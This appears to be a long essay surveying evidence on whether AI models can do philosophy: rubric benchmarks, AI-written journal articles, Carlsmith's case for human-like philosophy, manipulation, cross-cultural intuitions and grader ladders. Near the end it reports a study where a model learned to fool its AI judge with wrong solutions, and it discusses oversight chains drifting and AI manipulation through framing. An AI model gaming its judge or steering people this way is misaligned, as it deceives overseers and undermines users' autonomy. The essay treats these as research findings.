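Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything a good analysis might consider, while the models wrote essays. A good essay may leave out many relevant points. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered in 100 cases.

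| Model | Captured by the model's rubric | Captured by its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

On the rubrics, the models captured far more of the relevant considerations than their essays had suggested they could. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of them, and the small Mistral model from 2023 captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these models do about equally well on the test, it can't be measuring much of what makes the larger ones better reasoners.

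The ability to list moral considerations may depend mostly on having read how people discuss moral problems. Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague has been drinking at work. A weak model can list patient safety, loyalty, confidentiality and the colleague's livelihood, because these come up in many similar discussions. It may still fail to judge how much the answer should change if the colleague works in the records office and never treats patients.

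On this reading, the result supports part of the either-or argument. Ordinary pretraining seems to teach even small models many of the moral considerations that philosophers look for, so developers may not need to teach these separately. The result also fits the claim that a weak system can learn philosophy superficially without being able to use it, since the small models fell well behind when they had to write an answer.

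A long list also has an advantage over an essay because it can cover many points without ordering them, and the capture score does not penalise irrelevant ones. In a further comparison, Zhu and Lazar found 2.26 times as many considerations unique to the models' rubrics as unique to the philosophers'. Some of the models' additions may be insightful, but the largest group concerned matters such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way and suggesting practical steps. The models had almost as many unique criteria about consequences, harms and benefits as the philosophers did (878 versus 917).

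Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion was supposed to reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rated many as failing this standard, and after a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers replaced 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 89.0%, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9%.

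Their optimistic reading is weakest here. Some of the original criteria required an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning, which is harder than just mentioning it but closer to what philosophers do. If more general wording makes a very small model look as good as a leading one, it may have removed some of the difficulty that was worth testing.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. They also point out that no people wrote open answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether a philosopher would score above or below 60%.

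### Attempts at original philosophy

Recognising a good point in someone else's argument is different from contributing a new one. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, models were best at finding counterexamples at the start, when the definitions were simple. Claude Opus 4.5 challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun with the case of a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the game, and every human rater accepted it. When Opus rated its own counterexamples, it accepted 69% of the first ones but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. Showing it the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

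Drucker and Mahowald note that human philosophers have improved their analyses of difficult concepts, such as causation, over long periods. Nobody has shown that people would do better than Opus in ten quick rounds. Still, the later definitions grew mainly by adding exceptions, without a new idea that would make the exceptions unnecessary.

Across all rounds, 36% of Opus's counterexamples were valid, compared with 21% for a mixture of three other models. This again fits the view that general ability helps, although mixing the models may also have lowered their score.

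Mathematical skill should carry over easily to formal ethics. An impossibility proof in ethics shows that several attractive principles cannot all be true. The mathematics is often simple, and the hard part is finding principles that make the result interesting. In an informal trial, a writer asked Claude for new proofs of this kind in three separate sessions. One proof showed that being unsure which moral theory is right does not avoid a known impossibility result about comparing populations. The writer found this somewhat interesting but fairly obvious. Another proof depended entirely on one definition, and the third was a special case of a theorem the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Claude recognised the faults in the last two without being told.

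Three quick attempts are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a model could be good at mathematics and still produce dull philosophy. Software can reward a valid proof but not an interesting choice of principles. Pretraining text may also contribute, since it probably contains much more bad philosophical reasoning than bad mathematics.

Models have done more when a person supplied the idea. *Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026) describes a session with OpenAI's Deep Research about a paradox from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so it seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about the paradox accept that it is evidence, though very weak. John Q objected that in a world with just one raven and one shoe, whose colours are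 independent, seeing the shoe gives you no evidence about the raven's colour.

Deep Research replied that the statistician I. J. Good had made a more complicated version of this argument in the 1960s. It defended the majority view vigorously, supplied useful references and led John Q to refine his position. It eventually agreed with him and produced a paper that looked like a standard journal article. It was plainly useful as a research assistant, but its agreement is harder to assess because models tend to end up agreeing with their users.

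In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed PhD supervisor. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. So the article shows that a model can write most of a publishable paper, but not that it can find a thesis worth defending.

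The article's publication is also weaker evidence of quality than usual. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal hoped the article would provoke questions about AI and scholarship. Later that month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

Many other papers contain AI-written text without disclosing it. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), the philosopher Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI, though the figure depends on the detection software and how strictly it is set. This help can be anything from polishing sentences to writing whole arguments, so the estimate doesn't measure how good AI is at philosophy. Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy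 Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) reports that some journals have received large numbers of AI-generated submissions and that referees have used AI to write reports. An AI-written paper that passes review may therefore have been judged partly by AI.

A better test is under way in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised for original essays written primarily by AI. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, will announce the results at the end of January. Entrants had to explain how they produced their essays, which should help the judges see how much of the thinking came from people. The results will show how good the best entries are, but not how often a model writes essays that good, because an entrant could generate a thousand essays and submit three.

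### What philosophers make of the models

Philosophers who have used the models disagree about them, partly because they disagree about what philosophy is for. Bentham's Bulldog places the models somewhere between most undergraduates and PhD students, which is among the more favourable judgments of the models themselves. Others are more optimistic about what people can build with them. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, even though he thinks many of the AI-generated papers now reaching journals are of dubious quality.

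*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It divides work on a philosophical question into separate AI tasks for finding sources, developing arguments and examining objections. The system records the premises of each argument and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that later work can challenge either. It also uses Lean, a proof-checking program, to check arguments it has put into formal language. Lean would accept the argument about Aunt Dahlia because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it cannot settle the dispute over whether one of those premises is already a moral claim.

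In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman argues that philosophy has never accumulated agreed truths and never will, so it makes no sense to praise AI for adding to them. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science. If he is right, none of the tests above measures what matters most in philosophy.

A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that philosophers at least accumulate knowledge about arguments, such as which objections a theory faces and which versions of it avoid them. Much of this work involves trying many combinations of claims and objections, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at it. That is plausible for combinations of known objections, but Drucker and Mahowald's results suggest a limit, since Opus kept producing objections after it had largely run out of good ones.

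Experience with the models does not necessarily bring philosophers closer to agreement. Weinberg, in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), reports on a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised answers and interviewed them about AI. As the participants came to recognise the models' formal competence, they also narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical. They may have changed their standard simply because the models had met the old one. Or they may have seen a machine write a tidy argument without any grasp of why the question matters, and learned that tidiness was never the main thing. With only 16 participants, the study cannot show which explanation is more common.

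### Separating ability from reading

All of these results have the same limitation as evidence on whether AI must learn philosophy from human philosophers or can rely on general ability. The models that did well have more general ability than earlier ones, but they were also trained on a great deal of philosophy. When a model finds a flaw in an argument, it may have worked it out or reproduced a similar discussion from its training data.

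Drucker and Mahowald raise the possibility that a model can define lying, consent and knowledge well just because it has read philosophers' extensive writing about them. Philosophers have written much less about weeds and sandwiches, so comparing a model's definitions of the two groups of concepts is a simple way to look for the effect of reading. But a difference could also arise because some concepts are harder to define than others.

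In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian commentary on automating philosophy, Laas suggests that models may well raise questions and offer new ways of seeing the world within the limits of their training data. He leaves open whether they could produce something that nobody could derive from that data, such as a new school of philosophy. Most professional philosophers would not meet that standard.

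An experiment could more directly separate the effect of general ability from the effect of having read philosophy. Researchers would train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, but for one of them they would replace the philosophy with other careful writing, such as history and law. They would ask both models philosophical questions in everyday language, so that the model trained without philosophy was not at a disadvantage for never having seen words like "utilitarianism". Philosophers would assess the answers without knowing which model had written them.

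If the two models did equally well, reading philosophy would add little to general ability. If the model without philosophy did worse, the researchers could see how much philosophy it needed to catch up. If it needed only a few papers, it probably had the ability already. If it needed thousands, philosophers' work was probably teaching it something substantial.

The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. If the either-or argument is right, reading philosophy should matter less as general ability increases. A gap that stayed the same or widened in larger models would count against the argument.

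Comparing models trained with and without philosophy is difficult in practice. The models cheap enough to train twice are the least informative, because a small model may do badly either way, and training two leading models for one experiment would be extremely expensive. Filtering the training data is also imperfect. Removing only academic philosophy would leave many philosophical arguments in place, but removing everything that resembles an argument about right and wrong might also damage the general abilities researchers want to keep constant.

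Work on other subjects suggests that filtering a topic out of training data can succeed at a modest scale. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The models knew much less about it but did about as well as before on unrelated tests. Philosophy would be harder to remove because it overlaps with so much other writing.

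Researchers could also test models trained only on old text. The Ranke-4B models, announced in 2025, learned only from text written before cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946, all of which predate Gettier's paper, the trolley cases and Newcomb's problem. Researchers could give such a model the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and ask it for a counterexample. They could also tell it the story of Smith and the ten coins and ask whether Smith knows who will get the job, which would test its judgment separately from its ability to invent a counterexample.

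This would test whether an AI could take a step that philosophers had not yet taken, not whether it could do philosophy without having read any, since the model could have read everyone from Plato to Bertrand Russell. The researchers would also have to search the old text for passages that come close to that step. In 1912, for example, Russell described a man who correctly believes that the previous prime minister's last name began with a B, but only because he thinks Balfour held the office, when in fact Campbell-Bannerman did. Russell concluded that the man's true belief was not knowledge. A model that had read this passage would have a much smaller step to take. The Ranke models, with four billion parameters, are also very weak by current standards, so they might fail only because they are too small.

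## Whether good philosophy depends on being human

A model that had never read any philosophy might reason very well and still reach conclusions people would reject. It might start from different intuitions, or apply familiar concepts to new cases in ways people would not accept. A test of reasoning skill could miss this, because each of the model's arguments might be as careful as a good philosopher's.

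### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

Carlsmith approaches the issue through out-of-distribution generalisation, a standard problem in machine learning in which a system must handle cases outside the range of examples it was trained on. People have the same problem with their concepts. Everyone knows what it is to break a promise to a friend, but if a woman promises her father never to sell his house, and a digital copy of her sells it after her death, it is unclear whether anyone has broken a promise. Philosophy is one way people decide what to say about such cases.

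His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A world with advanced AI will contain many cases that existing concepts do not clearly cover, and AIs will have to decide some of them.
2. In some of these cases, there may be no uniquely correct way to extend the concept.
3. People may still care which way an AI extends it, because one way is theirs.
4. Nobody can yet describe the human way well. It is probably complicated and depends on accidents of human psychology.
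5. People may therefore need AIs that do human-like philosophy, the kind people would endorse on reflection.

The ethics of medical experiments on pigs illustrates how the second step could be true. Two people might agree that suffering is bad and that human lives matter more than pigs' lives. One extends these values by asking what a pig can feel, and the other by asking what people owe to animals they have bred and raised. They could reach different verdicts on the experiments without either making a factual or logical mistake.

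Carlsmith suspects the point also applies outside ethics, for example when science changes and people have to decide whether an old concept still fits. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", but physicists kept it after they split the atom. Chemists dropped the word "phlogiston" when they found that burning things do not release the substance it was supposed to name. Another species could have discovered the same physics and chemistry but made different choices about which words to keep.

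The second step is the easiest to dispute, since a question can have a correct answer that nobody knows how to find. The third step is weaker for very strange cases. Carlsmith notes that someone who values life may not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation counts as alive, because the features that make the case unclear also make it matter less. The argument is therefore most convincing for cases that are both unclear and important.

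Carlsmith does not think an AI's concepts have to match human ones exactly. An AI could have a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, apply it to new cases in a slightly inhuman way, and still be honest whenever it matters. Honest people also differ a little about what honesty requires. But there is less room for such differences when a case is both unclear and important, because the verdict may depend on fine details of the concept.

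### Knowing how people reason and reasoning that way

Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy by default because a superintelligence would know better than people do how people would extend their own ethics. The harder part is disposition, meaning whether an AI actually reasons that way when it matters, since it could know how people would reason and still reason differently.

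Developers might find it harder to give an AI the right disposition for philosophy than for other fields where answers are hard to check. There is a fact about whether a new technology will turn out to be safe, so different species would probably arrive at similar ways of assessing it, and an AI might pick these up from its other training. But if the human way of doing ethics is only one of many, nothing would lead an AI to that one in particular. Developers can also let an AI practise forecasting on next month's events, but they have no similar way to let it practise ethics.

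Even if AIs eventually become good at philosophy, this could happen too late. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may want help with philosophy from earlier systems, which might need special training. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai worried about AIs that surpass people in most fields while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted, by which time it may be too late to stop. Dai later saw one narrow way to avoid this: the AIs might realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what that implies. Dai expects AIs to lack this ability by default as well, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than skill at philosophy.

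Carlsmith proposes training that draws on both sides of the debate about imitation. He wants developers to train AIs in related abilities, such as the analytic reasoning of lawyers and the humility of good forecasters. He also wants them to collect excellent examples of human philosophy, especially of people who have to extend a principle to a real situation they face. By that criterion, a recording of a hospital ethics committee might be more useful than a journal article.

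Examples can also show an AI that already reasons well which of several ways of reasoning people want, much as a good writer who joins a newspaper reads its back issues to learn the house style. The either-or argument leaves out this use of examples because it is only about whether imitation could give an AI an ability it lacks.

### Manipulation

Carlsmith's main example of an important but unclear concept is manipulation. He thinks people would care a great deal, even after reflection, about whether AIs were manipulating them, and that systematic manipulation of humanity would be a catastrophe. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but people disagree about whether emotional rhetoric is. Highly capable AIs will predict and control people's reactions much better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can, so they will constantly face cases that people have never had to settle.

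A woman might ask such an AI whether to leave a secure job and open a bakery. The AI predicts that she will stay if it begins with how many bakeries fail, and leave if it begins with what old people regret. Both sets of facts are true and relevant. A human adviser also has to begin somewhere, but does not know that the order will settle her decision. The AI does know, so when it chooses the order, it also chooses what she will do. It could toss a coin to avoid steering her towards its own preference, but then her career would depend on chance.

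Carlsmith gives three reasons why asking people what they consider manipulative may not work. The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the way the AI explains the situation may determine the answer. In the bakery case, the AI could ask, "May I put the facts in the order I think will help you most?" and the woman would say yes. Or it could ask, "May I choose an order that I know will decide this for you?" and she would say no. Both questions describe the same plan accurately, so the AI needs a view about what counts as a fair way of asking before it can choose between them.

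People can be influenced in this way even without a superintelligence. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

Developers could reduce the problem by asking many people the same question in different wordings and letting the AI act only where the answers agree. This would work for some cases, but the AI would still have to extend the concept itself where the answers changed with the wording or where nobody could follow the description.

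Carlsmith also thinks that much of AI safety needs no subtle philosophy. An AI can see that people would object to its killing them or lying about its motives without analysing any concept. He therefore suggests first building AIs that avoid such obvious wrongs and then using them to help with harder philosophical questions. The question of manipulation is difficult to postpone in this way, because those AIs could already manipulate the people they were helping.

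### Human judgments as evidence and as subject matter

How much an AI should defer to human judgments depends on what makes philosophical claims true. Some truths may be independent of what anyone thinks. If the past is as real as the present, for example, that is so even if everybody denies it. On such questions, human judgments are fallible evidence. If moral truths are also independent of attitudes, people have often been wrong about them, since many societies accepted slavery for centuries. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, treat humanity's poor moral record as a reason not to simply align AI with human preferences. Where truth doesn't depend on what people think, an AI should use human judgments when they are likely to be reliable and depart from them when it has better evidence, because copying them faithfully would preserve their errors.

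Other philosophical truths may depend on human attitudes. If an act is wrong because people would condemn it after careful reflection, then an AI has to study people, among other things, to know that it is wrong. It could not find the answer by reasoning alone, any more than it could deduce the rules of cricket. A person's judgment about the act could still be mistaken, because people are often wrong about what they would think if they knew more.

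Even then, the AI would not have to reason as people do. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* pointed out that a person's philosophy "can be studied from outside", through their writing and mental states. A linguist who doesn't think in Yoruba can still work out which sentences its native speakers will accept. Similarly, an AI could predict people's verdicts on new cases, learn which facts and arguments change their minds, and test its predictions on people it had not studied. The AI would need a great deal of information about people, but philosophers' arguments would be only a small part of it.

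The AI would also have to decide which judgments to predict. If people settle on different views after hearing the same arguments in different orders, a record of their reactions does not show which view is the considered one. Dai made a related point in replying to the commenter that the aim is to learn how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, which a description of actual reasoning may not reveal. The commenter suggested developing a general theory of what people ought to do and applying it to philosophy. Each version of the theory would help produce a better one, as programmers use an early version of a compiler, a program that translates code, to build the next. This could work, but people are the obvious source of the first version.

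Reflective equilibrium is one possible standard for good philosophy, but a commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned that building it into the definition of human-like philosophy could be a mistake, and cited critics including Peter Singer. In 1974, Singer argued that many common moral judgments are probably left over from discarded religions and old customs, so a moral theory gains little support from matching them.

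Studying people's attitudes also cannot show which questions depend on those attitudes. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, nobody can verify the claim that moral facts are only facts about what people would value under ideal conditions. Anyone who claims to know this is claiming philosophical knowledge that cannot be verified.

Another participant in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* distinguished uncertainty from indecision. Someone who wonders whether crabs feel pain may be missing a fact, while someone who wonders whether to care about beautiful places that nobody will ever see may know all the facts and still have to decide. The two can feel the same. An AI could help with uncertainty by finding the answer, but if it treated indecision the same way, it might present its own choice as a discovery.

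### Whether a mind can choose its starting points

This sort of indecision may extend to the foundations of reasoning if a mind's priors and decision theory are as open to choice as its final goals, as a commenter in the same discussion suggested. Priors are how likely a mind considers each possibility before seeing any evidence.

Bayes' rule shows when a difference in priors matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

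Two minds might disagree about whether crabs feel pain, with one putting the probability at 50% and the other at 1%. Both learn that crabs will give up a good shelter to avoid electric shocks, and both consider this ten times as likely if crabs feel pain than if they don't. The first moves to 91% and the second to only 9%. After two more independent observations of the same strength, they are at 99.9% and 91%, so the evidence has nearly ended their disagreement.

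That happens only because the two minds agree about what the evidence means. A third mind might think that crabs would avoid shocks just as often if they felt nothing. Its multiplier is one, so no number of such observations will change its view. Many philosophical disputes are more like this. If the dispute is about whether pain in crabs *matters*, it is not even clear what would count as a relevant observation.

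A mind's choice of decision theory may be less free than its choice of goals, because some theories can imply that an agent should replace them. Suppose an agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem knows that a predictor will examine it tomorrow. By its own theory, it would do better to turn itself today into an agent that takes one box. But if the predictor examined it yesterday, the theory still implies that it should take both, so this pressure does not lead every agent to the same view.

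The commenter who wrote about "spotlighted" concepts gave another reason to expect agreement: simple and useful ideas should recur in many minds. An AI with implausible priors about chemistry would be a bad chemist, and its developers would soon notice. This limits the possible starting points for questions that affect practical success, but does little to limit them for questions about what is worth wanting, since two equally successful minds could want different things.

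Leahy found it plausible that there is no "right way" to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Another participant replied that this would make human work on philosophy more urgent. A very capable AI might later find the right way if there is one, but if there isn't, people need to decide which approaches they endorse before they hand decisions to agents smarter than themselves.

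### Whether philosophy requires feeling

An AI might also lack experiences that some philosophical questions require. For example, an AI unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog also considers the more general worry that a mind may have to be conscious to understand consciousness well enough to answer questions about it. This worry resembles Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red.

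One reply is that AIs can absorb the relevant judgments from human text. People also rely on testimony this way. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can learn that broken bones are terrible for other people and reason well about when to give them painkillers.

Relying on testimony is riskier in cases that people have rarely discussed. After certain brain injuries, for example, some patients say that they feel pain but do not mind it. Someone who has felt pain can try to imagine this and ask what, if anything, would still be bad about it. An AI without feelings could reason only from the little that people have said about such cases. Relying on testimony would also make the AI dependent on humans, although ordinary people's descriptions of pain might help it as much as philosophers' arguments.

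Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if philosophy requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do it, and adds that even views on which consciousness depends on what a mind is made of normally allow for conscious digital minds of the right kind. That is too optimistic about some theories. Integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious whatever program it ran, though differently built hardware might be. Developers would also need to know whether they had built a conscious AI, which is an unsolved question, and such an AI might be able to suffer.

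Philosophy could depend on people however well an AI reasons. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argued that philosophers may gain something valuable in itself by working towards an understanding, alone or with others. That value could outweigh the efficiency of giving the work to language models. This is a good reason for people to keep doing philosophy, but it does not count against using an AI's answer when a hospital needs a decision within days.

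### How much intuitions vary between cultures

Human-like philosophy would be easier to define if people everywhere had similar intuitions. The commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who first stated the either-or argument recalled research showing that intuitions about thought experiments are "fairly stable" across people. Research supports this for some cases, but early results suggested that intuitions differ.

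In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American students a story like Gettier's. Bob believes his friend Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. He does not know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Among students with a Western background, 74% said Bob only believes Jill drives an American car and does not really know it. The figure was 43% for students of East Asian background and 39% for those of South Asian background.

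Many philosophers took this as a warning that they had mistaken local habits for facts about knowledge. But each of the two smaller groups had only 23 students, and several later attempts to repeat the result found no such difference. In 2024, Braeden Hall and colleagues reported a much larger study of 4,724 people in 19 regions worldwide. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to say that someone had knowledge in an ordinary case as in a case like Gettier's. The size of the effect depended on the story, so the intuition seems widespread but not very strong.

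Moral intuitions also are partly shared across countries and partly variable. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected responses to three trolley cases from 70,000 people in 42 countries. Of the respondents, 81% accepted diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. Acceptance fell to 72% when the track looped back and the one person's body stopped the trolley, and to 51% when someone had to be pushed into the trolley's path. The order was the same in every country, but the levels of acceptance varied substantially.

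Intuitions about names may differ more. In a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a man called Gödel is famous for a theorem he stole from a man called Schmidt. Kripke and many other philosophers treated it as obvious that someone who has heard only that "Gödel proved the theorem" is talking about the thief when they use the name, not about Schmidt. In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues found that only about 57% of the answers from American students agreed, compared with about 32% from students in Hong Kong.

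An AI could therefore learn some patterns from almost any group of people, such as that pushing is harder to justify than diverting, but not whether to push, because a worldwide majority of 51% is hardly a consensus. Philosophers disagree too. In a 2020 survey of the profession by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% said that one ought not to push and 22% that one ought to, though the wording and answer choices differed from those in Awad's study.

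All these studies recorded people's first reactions. Human-like philosophy, as Carlsmith defines it, depends on what people would endorse after reflection, and reflection might bring cultures closer together or drive them apart. It would be more informative to show people from several countries the same arguments over some months and record how their views changed than to run another survey of first reactions.

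### Disagreement about what counts as good philosophy

Philosophers also disagree about what good reflection looks like. An analytic philosopher might recommend judging whether something is true by evidence, logic and consistency with what people already know. An admirer of Derrida might object that the analytic philosopher is assuming there is a fixed truth, and that philosophy should examine that very assumption. The analytic philosopher cannot settle the matter with a clear argument, because they also disagree about the value of that kind of clarity.

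In reply to Carlsmith, Dai argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong because people disagree so much, even within the analytic tradition. Developers seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent or somehow have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions. Dai finds both options unacceptable, along with any compromise between them.

Disagreement between traditions shows that at least one is wrong only if they give incompatible answers to the same question. If some answers depend on a community's attitudes, two traditions could each be right about what their own members would endorse. The disagreement would then count less against philosophy, but developers would still have to choose between the answers.

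Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even after reflection. He compares asking whose philosophy an AI should do to asking whose values it should have. He takes no strong position on either question, but assumes that the answer will be some person or group of people. For many purposes, an AI could adapt to whoever is asking, telling a Kantian what follows from Kant's principles and a utilitarian what would produce the most well-being. It could not do this when advising a government on whether digital minds should have legal rights, because the same law would apply to Kantians and utilitarians.

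## How people could tell that an AI reasons better than human philosophers

If developers built an AI that reasoned better than any living philosopher, without training it to imitate philosophers, the either-or argument would be right about that AI. But a health minister who asked it whether to ban medical experiments on pigs would still need a reason to follow its advice, because a confused AI might answer just as fluently. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar point about politics. If ChatGPT recommends regulations that favour its maker, people may doubt the advice however capable the system is.

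### Judging philosophy and producing it

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. One reason to expect this is that a writer has to search for a good argument and a reader does not. Someone trying to refute a definition of knowledge may go through hundreds of cases before finding a counterexample, but a reader of Gettier's paper has to consider only two.

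The Parfit example is limited evidence that readers can recognise a better philosopher, because most of them hear about his reputation before they open his books. A fairer test would be to remove the names from papers by great and mediocre philosophers and ask students to rank the papers. Even if the students did well, this would show only that they can recognise philosophers whom experts already admire. A chess beginner can tell that a grandmaster is better than a club player by looking at who wins, but philosophy has no such results, so readers have to understand the arguments to judge who reasons better.

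Arguments also become harder to judge as they get longer. Gettier's paper is about three pages long, but a 300-page theory of consciousness might depend on one subtle mistake that could take more skill to find than to make.

Dai doubts that people are good at recognising good philosophy, even when humans write it. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai cites the many professional philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who agrees with those philosophers will reject this evidence, but the disagreement among experts supports Dai's doubt whichever answer is right, as long as both camps are answering the same question. In that case, a large share of the experts have failed to recognise the better case, even after reading the arguments for both.

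This is stronger evidence that philosophers misjudge conclusions than that they misjudge individual arguments. When Cooper and colleagues' raters discussed their disagreements about particular critiques, nearly all the large disagreements shrank. People may therefore be able to grade an AI's objections before they can grade its overall views.

### Approval and persuasion

Dai also worries about training AIs on human approval. An AI trained this way might become so skilled at finding arguments that look good to people that nobody would discover it was bad at philosophy. Or people might discover this only after a company had built the AI, when nobody would want to tell the investors they had lost their money.

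Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how approval can fail to match quality. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it for convincing a weaker model that its solutions were correct. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them as rewards.

The stronger model's accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With rewards based on the correct answers instead, accuracy reached about 77%.

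Developers who trained an AI on philosophers' approval would see only the approval rising, so they would not know when to stop training. But the judge in this experiment was an AI, and experienced philosophers might be harder to fool.

Other experiments have measured how well AIs persuade people. Forethought (2026), a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, reviews them in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*. In one study, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, although the donations were only fractions of a pound. Forethought concludes that, across all the ways people persuade one another, current AIs are probably still less persuasive than the typical professional. They do best in single text conversations. Since a philosopher would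 usually assess an AI's argument in that setting, the laboratory results may be more relevant here than the overall comparison.

A good argument should persuade people. To check how much their approval depends on the argument's quality, researchers could have an AI argue for free will to one group of philosophers and against it to another. If both groups found its case convincing, their approval would be little help in deciding which conclusion to accept.

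### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AIs and each generation of AIs then grades the next. This relies on people being able to judge philosophy somewhat above their own level. The philosophers' grades would help developers produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs could then grade work too advanced for the philosophers to grade.

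One objection is that mistakes can build up. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of producing graders that still reward good philosophy and not something that resembles it. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the graders still do so after ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance that one round keeps the standard intact | Still intact after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
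|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Using fewer rounds would help only if each one stayed as reliable, but each generation would then have to judge philosophy much further above its own level. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this trade-off for weaker AIs that supervise stronger ones. In its model, oversight works only if every step succeeds, so the paper multiplies the steps' chances of success and looks for the number of steps that makes the product highest.

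"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated that oversight in which AIs debate before a weaker judge had a 51.7% chance of success when the final system was 400 points above the first supervisor on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%. The estimated chance of success was lower when the final system was even stronger. These estimates come from older models and questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how well such oversight would work in philosophy.

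Real rounds would probably not be independent. Graders with a slightly distorted standard might choose successors whose standard was worse, which would make the ladder less reliable than the table suggests. But a more able generation might also notice and correct an earlier mistake. It would be more likely to correct a mistake that led to a contradiction than a consistent but wrong view of what matters.

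Graders are likely to be biased against strange conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to grade reasoning rather than agreement, but allows that a sufficiently wrong conclusion is evidence of bad reasoning. An AI that concludes the Earth is flat has clearly gone wrong, but this rule is harder to apply in ethics. In about 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. He never published it, and many graders of the time would have taken its conclusion as proof that he had reasoned badly. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre.

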